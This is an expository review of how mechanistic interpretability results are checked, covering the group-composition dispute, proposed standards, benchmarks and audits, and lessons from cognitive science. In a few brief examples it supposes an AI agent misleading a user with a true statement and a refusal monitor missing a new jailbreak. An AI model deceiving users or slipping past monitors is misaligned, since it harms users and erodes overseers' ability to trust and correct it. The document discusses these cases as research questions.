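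### Two accounts of the same network

The best-documented dispute of this kind is about group composition. In mathematics, a *group* is a collection of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. The six ways to rearrange three cards form a group. For example, swapping the first two cards and then the last two has the same effect as moving the first card to the end. The networks in the dispute had one hidden layer, and most of the argument concerned the 120 rearrangements of five cards. Given any two of these, a network had to output the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing both in order.

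Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. With three cards, the method is easy to picture. Put the cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that each rearrangement becomes a turn or a flip of the triangle. Each turn or flip can be written as a table of four numbers, a 2 × 2 matrix. The network would then take three steps:

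1. Look up the matrices for the two rearrangements.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combination.
3. For each possible answer, multiply by the matrix that undoes it and add up the diagonal of the result.

If the answer is right, undoing it returns the triangle to its starting position, and the diagonal adds up to 2. Undoing a wrong answer leaves either a flip, which gives 0, or a turn of 120 degrees, which gives −1. The network chooses the answer with the highest score. The Fourier method for clock-style addition is a special case in which all the matrices are rotations.

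Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case with single numbers. They concluded that the networks use *cosets*, which here are sets of rearrangements that have the same effect on one card or position, such as all those that move the first card to the end.

Suppose a network has to work out whether the combined rearrangement moves the first card to third place. The first rearrangement moves that card to some position p. The second fills third place with whatever card is in some position q. The card ends up third exactly when p and q are the same. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

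| Position | Number if this is p | Number if this is q |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −2 | 2 |

The sum is zero only when p equals q. Neurons in these networks turn negative sums into zero, so a single neuron misses some mismatches. A second neuron with the signs reversed has to catch them. When either neuron is active, the network favours answers that do not put the first card third. Nine such questions, one for each card and position, rule out every wrong answer.

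### Why the usual evidence fitted both

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence by the standards of the field. In their main network, two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. Removing the part of the activity that matched the product of the larger matrices raised the network's error from almost zero to above the level of random guessing.

The three-card example shows how the coset account can fit such evidence. A wrong answer puts either one card in the right place or none, and the right answer places all three correctly. The matrix score is always one less than this number:

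| Possible answer | Matrix score | Cards in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 2 | 3 |
| Each of three wrong ones | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other two | −1 | 0 |

A network that counts agreements between cosets therefore produces outputs that look like the result of matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues prove a more general connection of this kind.

To separate the two accounts, they changed 128 trained networks in ways that should matter if the coset account is right. Reversing the signs of the numbers for one of the two rearrangements cut accuracy from almost 100% to 0%, because the numbers no longer cancelled, while reversing both left accuracy at 100%. The most distinctive test had a result that the matrix account gave no reason to expect. The networks' neurons turn negative sums into zero, and they replaced this rule with one that makes negative sums positive. A single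 neuron could then detect every mismatch, and the networks' error fell to less than a millionth of its already tiny value.

### The reconciliation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account described something real but left out how the neurons work together. In the triangle example, every turn or flip takes a given corner to one of three positions. A neuron could register the height of that position along a fixed line. This height can be calculated from the entries of the matrix, as the matrix account requires, and it takes only three values, one for each position, as the coset account requires. The numbers 2, 0 and −2 in the example are heights of this kind.

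The coset account did not specify which numbers a network uses, and the matrix account did not explain how the neurons multiply. The combined account has a neuron for each pair of corners, and all the neurons measure height along the same line. It also explains a puzzling result from the first paper: for five cards, networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of corners for the more common kind has 5 members, so a circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons, while the other kind needs 10 × 10 = 100.

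Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by how much each could prove about a network's accuracy. For a given network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of rearrangements, calculate a margin by which the idealised network is sure to prefer the right answer.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
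4. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right on that pair.

The share of pairs that pass is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Anyone can get the exact figure by running the network on every pair, so an explanation is useful here only if its proof is quicker. The results for 100 networks trained on five cards were as follows:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
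|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Combined account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Combined account, the 55 networks without known departures from it | 91.7% | not given |

The 0% does not refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires researchers to assume the worst about everything it leaves open. Wu and colleagues concede they may have been too pessimistic. The failures of their own account are more informative. It guaranteed close to 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for the rest, and when they examined the rest, they found that many did not work as the account describes. All 100 networks had the properties the earlier papers reported, so those properties could not have shown which networks the researchers understood.

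They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that cannot work as the coset account describes, and the results were in the same direction. A successful intervention may be only weak support for an explanation, even though a failed one can be strong evidence against it.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, begin their case for auditing with this dispute because both original papers had passed peer review and looked credible. Someone deciding whether to trust a medical system could not have told which paper to believe. But the dispute also led to progress, largely because all three groups studied the same task with the same type of network. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts and extends the work to longer sequences. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for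 Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds approximate cosets in networks that do clock-style addition, which connects the card problem with the earlier one.

### Would other disciplines have caught these mistakes?

Machine learning researchers found these problems through technical tests. A philosopher could have warned that a persuasive picture is not necessarily an explanation, but it took an experiment to show that guided backpropagation had this fault and the plain gradient did not. Nor could anyone have settled by discussion whether a network multiplies matrices. Adding a complexity scientist or a philosopher to the original teams would have helped only if someone had also run the tests.

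However, the tests borrow heavily from other fields. Adebayo and colleagues took the idea of randomising a network from statistics, where researchers compare a real result with results from scrambled data. Méloux and colleagues also took identifiability from statistics. One of the frameworks they recommend draws on cognitive neuroscience, which had its own warning about misleading results when a dead salmon seemed to show brain activity. Both accounts of group composition rely on mathematics that most machine learning researchers never study. Chughtai and colleagues trace their project to a conversation at a party, where two acquaintances realised that this mathematics applied to the five-card problem.

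Most of this is borrowing, which requires someone who knows the tool but not a joint field or even a joint project. Relying on a chance conversation to find that person is risky. But the randomisation check was in print by 2018, so a lack of outside ideas had little to do with the failure with autoencoders seven years later. Researchers had the check but no shared rule requiring them to run it on models of every size they make claims about.

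The XOR result is harder to resolve this way. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the criteria for success, so the rival explanations do not differ merely in purpose. Stricter criteria might rule out many of them, but if several remained, researchers would have to decide whether that was acceptable. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and philosophers of science have long debated whether we should expect evidence to favour one theory in such cases. For interpretability, the answer depends on whether researchers want to predict and control a model or to know what it is actually computing, and another benchmark would not settle that.

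## Which standards have been proposed, and would they narrow the field?

Since 2025, several groups have proposed common rules for checking interpretability results. For example, researchers might train a probe on one layer of a chatbot, find that it predicts with 90% accuracy whether the chatbot will refuse a request, and conclude that the layer "encodes refusal". Depending on the proposal, they would have to compare their result with results from random networks, reword their conclusion, look for the mechanism behind the refusals, or open their work to a public audit.

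### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict what the photographs showed. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. Thousands of tests will produce some false alarms, even if each has only a small chance of one.

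In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, who also led the study of XOR networks, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem in a harder form. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. Both simple correlations and a probe seemed to find information about whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes results that arise by chance, but it doesn't help when a result is far better than chance and still no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

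Their remedy for such cases is a test that researchers can run on almost any method. They apply the method to B copies of the network with random weights and count the number k that score at least as well as the trained network. Then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes for positive and negative reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the network on any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and survives random layers. The comparison therefore measures what training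 has added. In the imaginary refusal paper, the probe might be recognising words that are common in harmful requests. If probes on random copies of the chatbot reached 88%, the paper would have shown very little about the layer.

A random network cannot help when several explanations fit the trained one equally well. For this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers specify three things:

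1. The *questions* the explanation should answer about the network, and how much each one counts. An example is what the network would output if someone switched off a certain head.
2. The *candidates*, meaning the kinds of explanation they will consider, such as linear probes or circuits.
3. The *error measure*, which scores the difference between an explanation's answer and the network's actual behaviour.

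The error of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

If exactly one candidate has the lowest error, the evidence identifies the explanation. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. They should also report how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and their analytical choices.

A small example shows how the choice of questions matters. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If the only question is what the network outputs for each input, three circuits make no errors: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. A second question is what the network outputs when someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0. It outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting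 B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the full circuit. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

Meeting these requirements need not take much work. Researchers do not have to retrain the model, and some controls, such as shuffling the labels, can reuse activity they have already recorded. They also do not have to write out the formula, as long as they could state the three choices if asked.

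### Matching the claim to the evidence

The conclusion that a layer "encodes refusal" could mean several things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of causal question. Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before:

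| Kind of question | Example | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the layer's activity predict refusals? | Someone can read information about refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusals under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. Would a certain change in its activity have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in this case |

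Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the *estimand*, the exact quantity they are estimating. For the probe, this is how well the layer's activity predicts refusals. For an intervention, it might be the change in the refusal rate. They also want researchers to name the *intervention class*, the changes to the network that the claim covers, such as replacing the layer's activity with activity from another prompt. Finally, they want researchers to describe the *equivalence class*, all the explanations that fit their evidence equally well.

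The equivalence class depends on which experiments researchers have tried. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, a probe cannot show whether the layer contributes to refusals, or whether something earlier in the network, perhaps a record of the topic, affects both the layer and the refusals. Intervening on the layer can help separate these explanations, but it would not show that the layer is the only mechanism, or that it will work the same way on a new kind of jailbreak.

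To see how often papers claim too much, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the classification, and people checked part of it. Between 47% and 54% of the claims used wording that could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports, depending on how one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The figure is less certain than this range suggests, because the same model found a mismatch in only 41.9% of the claims when it classified them again using a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the papers' findings are untrustworthy, because researchers may use strong words out of habit.

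They also offer a seven-item checklist, which covers the estimand, the kind of evidence the method provides, the kind the claim needs, whether the two match, the alternatives that remain, the robustness tests, and the limits of the claim. The checklist also shows how hard it is to agree on what words mean. It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only an association, whereas the pilot study counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim. The imaginary refusal paper would therefore pass under the checklist but fail under the pilot study's rule. A safer claim would be that a probe can predict refusals from the layer on the prompts tested.

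### Causal abstraction and its limits

Researchers often use *causal abstraction* to show that a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose they think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. They run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. From the second run they take the activity that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers, which is 9, and insert it into the first run. If they are right, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers repeat such swaps, called *interchange interventions*, with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

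The network may not store the sum in particular neurons, so researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates, some of which should hold the sum. They swap those coordinates and convert the result back. In most studies, they allow only linear maps, assuming that the sum lies along certain directions in the activity. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and there is evidence that networks encode some information in other ways.

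Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map and some fairly weak assumptions hold. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs produce different activity, and that every possible output can be produced by some pattern of activity. A powerful enough map can then work out the input from the activity, calculate the required answer itself, and choose activity that produces it, so the network would get a perfect score even though the map did the calculation.

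They confirmed this on a task in which a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With flexible maps, both language models with random weights and small trained models that could not do the task matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. More flexible maps can make the result meaningless, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable. In their experiments, though, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the map is informative about the network. A paper that uses causal abstraction could therefore report results for maps of varying complexity and also test each one on a random network.

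### Criteria from the philosophy of science

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi start from what an explanation should be. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it concerns the neural network, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to useful fictions.
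- *Causal-mechanistic*: it traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

This proposal narrows the field most clearly. It excludes the refusal paper, because a probe finds only a correlation. It also excludes most attempts to explain a group of AI agents, and the formula for when induction heads form, because the formula is a general regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider such work useless, and they suggest that a new field could develop around whole AI systems.

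Two explanations may both meet these conditions and still disagree, as happened with the networks that combine card rearrangements. For such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a set of "explanatory virtues", which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They draw on Bayesian statistics, on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and the physicist David Deutsch, and on the idea that explanations should appeal to general laws. They give most weight to three virtues when choosing between explanations:

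- *Fruitfulness*: the explanation predicts observations that were not available when someone proposed it.
- *Simplicity*: this can mean that the explanation involves few entities, has a short description, or could come from a short computer program. These measures can rank explanations differently.
- *Being hard to vary*: no small change to the explanation would improve the balance between its fit to the data and its complexity.

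They also want explanations to connect separate observations, which they call *co-explanation*:

co-explanation = log [P(all observations together) / product of P(each observation)]

Each probability here assumes the explanation is true. Suppose an explanation gives two experimental results a probability of 0.5 each. If the explanation did not connect the results, the probability of getting both would be 0.25. If the explanation raises that probability to 0.4, its co-explanation is log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47.

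Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect simplicity and connections between observations. They favour compact proofs, the method that produced guaranteed accuracies for the card networks in a study Jaburi co-wrote. But such virtues cannot always decide between explanations. In the network with two identical copies of its input, the explanations "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that only a further experiment can rule them out.

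Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply three scientific criteria to whole families of methods. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds across repeated runs and changed inputs, and predictive if it says what will happen in new conditions. They judge that no family meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
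|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts first and base their answers on them | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues illustrate the need for reproducibility with a translation model. The model has to choose a gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. Suppose one neuron determines whether it chooses the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male", and only the first would suggest bias. Finding out which it represents requires examples from outside the training data.

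By this standard, the "yes" for probes seems generous, because the truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on sentences with "not". Lee and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at each entry, so the table is best read as expert opinion. Reproducibility and prediction may also depend more on the individual study than on the method, since one probe can fail on new data while another works.

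### Benchmarks and audits

Other proposals would change how researchers compare and review their results. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. In one part, researchers submit circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark measures how closely each reproduces the model's behaviour. In the other, they say where a model stores a given variable, such as an intermediate sum, and how to read it. The benchmark then changes the variable and checks whether the model's output changes as expected.

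On this second part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses interchange interventions to train an alignment map for a variable that researchers chose in advance. Geiger helped develop this method, but anyone can check the result because all methods are given the same test. This is an advantage over studies in which researchers choose their own measure.

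According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, methods that used non-linear functions substantially improved results on the same part of the benchmark. This may be because networks encode some variables non-linearly. But the proof by Sutter and colleagues suggests that a more powerful method may instead compute more of the result itself. A score on a trained model cannot distinguish these explanations, so the benchmark would be more informative if entrants also had to report their scores on random networks.

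Lan and colleagues propose that review should continue after publication. Researchers would use a public platform to post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper of their own. The platform would also host draft guidelines, which anyone could challenge with evidence, and record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the platform would warn everyone following the claim.

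They illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The researchers use activation patching to find the components responsible. The auditors repeat the experiment and get the same main results. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they measure the model's preference for "urgent" over "not urgent" instead, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. The auditors conclude that hospitals cannot rely on the study until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.

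The platform has no users yet and would need many. Checking other people's work takes time and earns little credit, so Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles on which researchers could build a reputation as reviewers. No one knows whether the profiles would attract enough people.

### Objections to common standards

One objection is that interpretability is too young for standards, or changes too quickly for them to last. Lan and colleagues reply that general methods such as activation patching are likely to survive, much as good programming practice has outlasted many programming tools. They would keep the guidelines minimal and open to revision. They also note that biologists agreed in 2001 on the minimum information to report about experiments that measure gene activity, and that medicine has a common system for rating how certain evidence is. These precedents show that other fields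 could agree on standards, but not how much the standards improved research.

The objection is stronger against some standards than others. Researchers have known since 2018 that probes and saliency maps need comparisons with random networks, so there is little reason to delay requiring these comparisons. A fixed definition of "feature" would be premature, because researchers still disagree about what networks encode and how.

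Checklists can also give false assurance. In the heart attack example, an auditor who checked only the data, the code and the replication would have approved a misleading study. Lan and colleagues accept that passing an audit does not prove a study right, and want audits to be one consideration among many. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a similar weakness, because researchers can choose the questions and candidates that favour their preferred explanation. They would have to disclose these choices, though, so a reader could see, for example, that they had considered only three circuits. Disclosure helps readers who know enough to see what is missing, but it does less for a hospital or regulator that looks only at whether the study passed.

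Benchmarks may also reward whatever is easy to score. To score an answer automatically, someone has to decide in advance what a good answer looks like. This favours methods that look for known variables over methods such as sparse autoencoders, whose main attraction is that they might find something unexpected. Testing methods on networks with known mechanisms would partly solve this problem. Lan and colleagues cite InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits. But a method that works on these may still fail on a model whose mechanisms nobody designed. Lan and colleagues also propose replacing benchmarks that turn out to be poor guides to real use.

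Pragmatic researchers may ask why any of this matters if a method works. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations on which the method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a refusal monitor might do well in tests by recognising familiar jailbreaks and then miss a new one. Pragmatists already try to choose proxies that resemble the real goal, so the disagreement is partly about how much more evidence is worth collecting.

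### Can one standard cover different kinds of work?

Most of these proposals concern experiments that test a definite claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts both exploratory research, which aims to find hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. Joshi and colleagues likewise say their checklist should not discourage exploration. These exemptions matter because the study of curve detectors began with such exploration.

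Conceptual and theoretical work fits these standards even less well. Joshi and colleagues left one of their 186 claims out of the main calculation because it came from conceptual analysis, which is not one of their three kinds of evidence. Comparison with a random network cannot show whether a definition of deception is good. A better test is whether the definition handles difficult cases, such as an AI agent that misleads a user with a true statement. A theorem like the one by Sutter and colleagues needs a correct proof and assumptions that hold for real networks. Empirical, conceptual and theoretical work could all follow a looser rule that requires researchers to state what the claim covers, what would count against it and which alternatives remain. A rule this general would not narrow the field much, and it would leave most of the judgement to reviewers.

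It is unclear who those reviewers would be. Lan and colleagues propose a platform with a general view, where anyone could comment, and a separate view for verified experts, who could comment only in the subfield where they had proved their expertise. A philosopher who noticed that a circuit paper used "represents" in two senses could not comment in the expert view without also qualifying in interpretability. Papers that combine fields would be even harder to review. For the work on belief states in transformers, one person might check the computational mechanics and another the interventions on the network, but someone would also have to judge whether the two parts support the same conclusion.

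The proposals draw heavily on other fields. The statistical one uses lessons from neuroscience and from psychology, where many published results failed to replicate. Joshi and colleagues rely on causal inference and also cite Quine and Davidson on the limits of interpretation, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi build on the philosophy of science. Common standards therefore need not isolate interpretability from other fields. But once outside ideas have become a checklist, researchers can apply them without speaking to anyone from the field they came from. They would still need outside help with cases the checklist does not cover.

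## What is the record of attempts to join disciplines?

Cognitive science is the closest precedent for combining interpretability with philosophy and complexity science. Philosophers, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists tried to build a joint science of the human mind. The project involved several of the same disciplines, and its founders also wanted to know how a complicated system represents and processes information. Further evidence comes from statistics on millions of papers and thousands of grant applications, and from close observation of a few collaborations.

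### Cognitive science as a precedent

In 1973 Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had moved from chemistry and physics to artificial intelligence, wrote that studies of AI might enrich the "cognitive sciences". As Sara Dellantonio and Luigi Pastore recount in the *Rivista Internazionale di Filosofia e Psicologia* (2023), he then suggested that the singular might be better, because ultimately nobody could study any of these subjects in isolation. The journal *Cognitive Science* followed in 1977 and a society in 1979. A 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation, a research funder, drew the field as a hexagon with psychology, linguistics, artificial intelligence, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology at its corners.

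Forty years later, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, examined whether the six had become one science. They used four indicators:

1. *Affiliations*: the departments of the authors of all 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000.
2. *Citations*: the journals that these articles cited, and the journals that cited them, in 2000, 2007 and 2014.
3. *Training*: the disciplines in which the staff of cognitive science doctoral programmes had taken their own doctorates.
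4. *Curricula*: what degree programmes in cognitive science teach.

More than half of the affiliations were in psychology. Computer science accounted for 8.5%, neuroscience 7%, philosophy 3% and anthropology 1%. Fewer than 10% were in cognitive science departments or programmes. The number of journals linked to *Cognitive Science* by citations fell by 23% over the period. Computer science journals dropped out, and philosophy and anthropology journals did not appear in any of the three years.

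The other two indicators were also discouraging. Only a handful of departments have ever awarded doctorates in cognitive science, and most of their staff trained in one of the older disciplines, though none in anthropology. Undergraduate programmes had no agreed curriculum. Núñez and colleagues concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field, which had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". Training is still a concern, and slides for a roundtable of the Cognitive Science Society (2025) quote these findings under the heading "Unidisciplinary training".

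### Was a single science ever the goal?

A journal of the same society published 11 commentaries on the paper, and several rejected its idea of success. For *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, the psychologist Gentner (2019) asked two of the founders what they had intended. Don Norman replied that he had never believed there would be a single coherent view of cognition. Allan Collins said they had just wanted a journal on the theoretical interactions between AI, psychology and computational linguistics.

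Gentner compares cognitive science to speakers of six languages trying to solve a common problem. They will not invent a new language, but each can learn one or two of the others, and the most productive exchanges will probably involve only two or three languages. She also argues that the field was open to new ideas because it had no fixed theory. In the 1980s most cognitive scientists assumed that the mind works with symbols, but researchers who modelled it with neural networks could still publish in the field's journal and speak at its conference, despite fierce opposition. If the field had settled on a core theory, it might have rejected this work, which was a precursor of today's language models.

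Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, agrees that many early researchers never aimed for one coherent field. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, argue that the criteria do not reflect the nature of the field, which they consider thriving in research and education. But the founders' replies are recollections from four decades later, and Longuet-Higgins hoped for something more unified. The early researchers seem to have disagreed about the goal, so their intentions cannot settle whether the field failed.

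Other replies concern the measurements. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, accepts that anthropology is badly underrepresented but shows how citation data can hide its influence. One article in *Cognitive Science*, about how people in rural Madagascar think about death, cited 51 sources. More than half were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish elsewhere, including in books. Bender also found that about 12% of the 442 contributions on special topics in the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, dealt with anthropology or culture, or used anthropological methods. That journal's editors deliberately look for work outside the mainstream, so the figure shows what active recruitment can achieve.

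Bender argues more broadly that diversity is a strength. The mind is hard to study, so researchers should try several approaches and combine them. To understand finger counting, for instance, they have to consider mental representation, the body and the culture in which people learn to count.

Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticises the method that Núñez and colleagues used to group journals by their citations. The method places each journal on one branch of a tree, so it is likely to misplace an interdisciplinary journal, which should have links to several branches. Schunn also sees the differences between departments as a sensible adaptation. No department can be strong in six disciplines, so one specialises in linguistics and another in neuroscience.

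The psychologist Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, objects to counting affiliations at all. He gives the example of a 1968 study of how people understand sentences, by a philosopher, a psychologist and a linguist. It took its theory from linguistics and its experiments from psychology, but it used no philosophy, even though one author was a philosopher. To find out which disciplines a paper draws on, someone has to read it. Coltheart therefore read all 131 papers that *Cognitive Science* published in 2021, and judged that 77 of them (59%) drew on at least two disciplines. The table compares his results with the affiliations:

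| Discipline | Share of affiliations since 2000 | Share of 2021 papers that combined it with psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | not given | 29% |
| AI and computer science | 8.5% | 20% |
| Philosophy | 3% | 14% |
| Neuroscience | 7% | 6% |
| Anthropology | 1% | 5% |

The two columns suggest that philosophy influences far more papers than philosophers write, although they cover different periods and the second depends on one reader's judgement. Coltheart also reports that all 131 papers drew on psychology, and concludes that psychology belongs at the centre of the field. That figure is less convincing, because he describes three of the same papers as purely about linguistics or AI.

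In their 2020 reply to the commentaries, Núñez and colleagues wrote that their argument depends on the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work. They said cognitive science began as a set of collaborations between disciplines and is still one, but has not become a cohesive field. They repeated that the data show an imbalance between the disciplines, no shared conceptual core and no consistent curriculum. Most of their critics would accept this description but deny that it amounts to failure. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against merging disciplines into one field than against collaboration between them.

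### How one discipline came to dominate

Gentner agrees with Núñez and colleagues that psychology has become too dominant. Two of the journal's four founders came from AI, and the other two were psychologists with a strong interest in it. In the issues Gentner sampled, psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in 1978 and over half by 2008. Gentner also reports Cooper's figures, which are based on the one or more fields that authors selected when they submitted a paper. Psychology's share fell from 78.0% of papers in 2002–2006 to 70.7% in 2015–2019, and the share for AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%.

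Some of this was beyond the field's control. Few philosophers wanted to take part, and many AI researchers moved to companies where they did not need to think about human cognition. But Gentner also blames reviewers who insisted that every paper include experiments on people. That standard is reasonable for most psychology, but it excludes good computer simulations and analyses of large collections of texts.

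The AI researchers Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019) offer a different explanation in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*. They argue that cognitive science came to focus almost entirely on the human mind, which cognitive psychology also studies, while the other disciplines had goals of their own. They propose widening the subject to intelligence in people, animals and machines, and in the abstract, which would make AI as central as psychology. They would also accept theories and working systems as contributions in their own right, and develop suitable ways to evaluate them.

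Both explanations apply to a joint field for AI. If the field aimed to explain how models produce their outputs, it would share that goal with interpretability, which has more people and money working on this question than philosophy does. Interpretability would then probably set the standards, and reviewers who applied its experimental tests to conceptual work would repeat the mistake Gentner describes.

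### Large studies of interdisciplinary research

The most cited statistical study is by Brian Uzzi and three colleagues, who analysed 17.9 million papers in 2013. For each paper, they listed every pair of journals in its references. They then compared how often each pair occurred together in the literature with how often it would occur if the citations were shuffled at random:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

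If two journals appear together 40 times, and shuffling gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, z is −3, so the combination is unusual. The researchers used each paper's median z to measure how conventional it was overall, and its lowest values to find its most unusual combinations. They defined a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited of its time. Among papers that were highly conventional overall but also contained some very unusual combinations, about 9% were hits, nearly twice the average. This result supports combining a solid base in one area with a few ideas from elsewhere more than it supports mixing disciplines equally.

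In 2016, Lindell Bromham and two colleagues reported on 18,476 funding proposals, both successful and unsuccessful, submitted to an Australian Research Council programme over five years. They measured how interdisciplinary each proposal was using the fields its applicants had listed, the proportion assigned to each field, and how distant the fields were from one another. In every year, more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. The data cannot establish whether reviewers were biased against such proposals or unable to judge them, or whether the proposals were weaker.

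Erin Leahey and two colleagues studied how interdisciplinary work affects scientists' careers, using data on almost 900 scientists at university research centres and their 32,000 articles. In 2017 they reported that scientists who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. They suggest that such work is harder to do and coordinate, and may also have more trouble in peer review. A young researcher who needs publications to get a permanent job could reasonably avoid interdisciplinary work.

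Newer studies mostly refine this picture:

- *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research*, from 2024, found that interdisciplinary papers take longer to reach their peak in citations. An early evaluation would therefore underrate them.
- Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy examined nearly 129,000 manuscripts submitted to 62 science journals, including rejected ones, in a study from 2025. Manuscripts with references from more varied fields were more likely to be accepted, while those whose topic spanned more fields were less likely. Editors and reviewers seem to welcome outside knowledge more than subjects that cross boundaries.
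- *Advancement of Circular Economy Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that papers by interdisciplinary teams tended to receive more citations whatever the number of authors. A larger team therefore does not explain the difference, at least in research on reusing materials and reducing waste.
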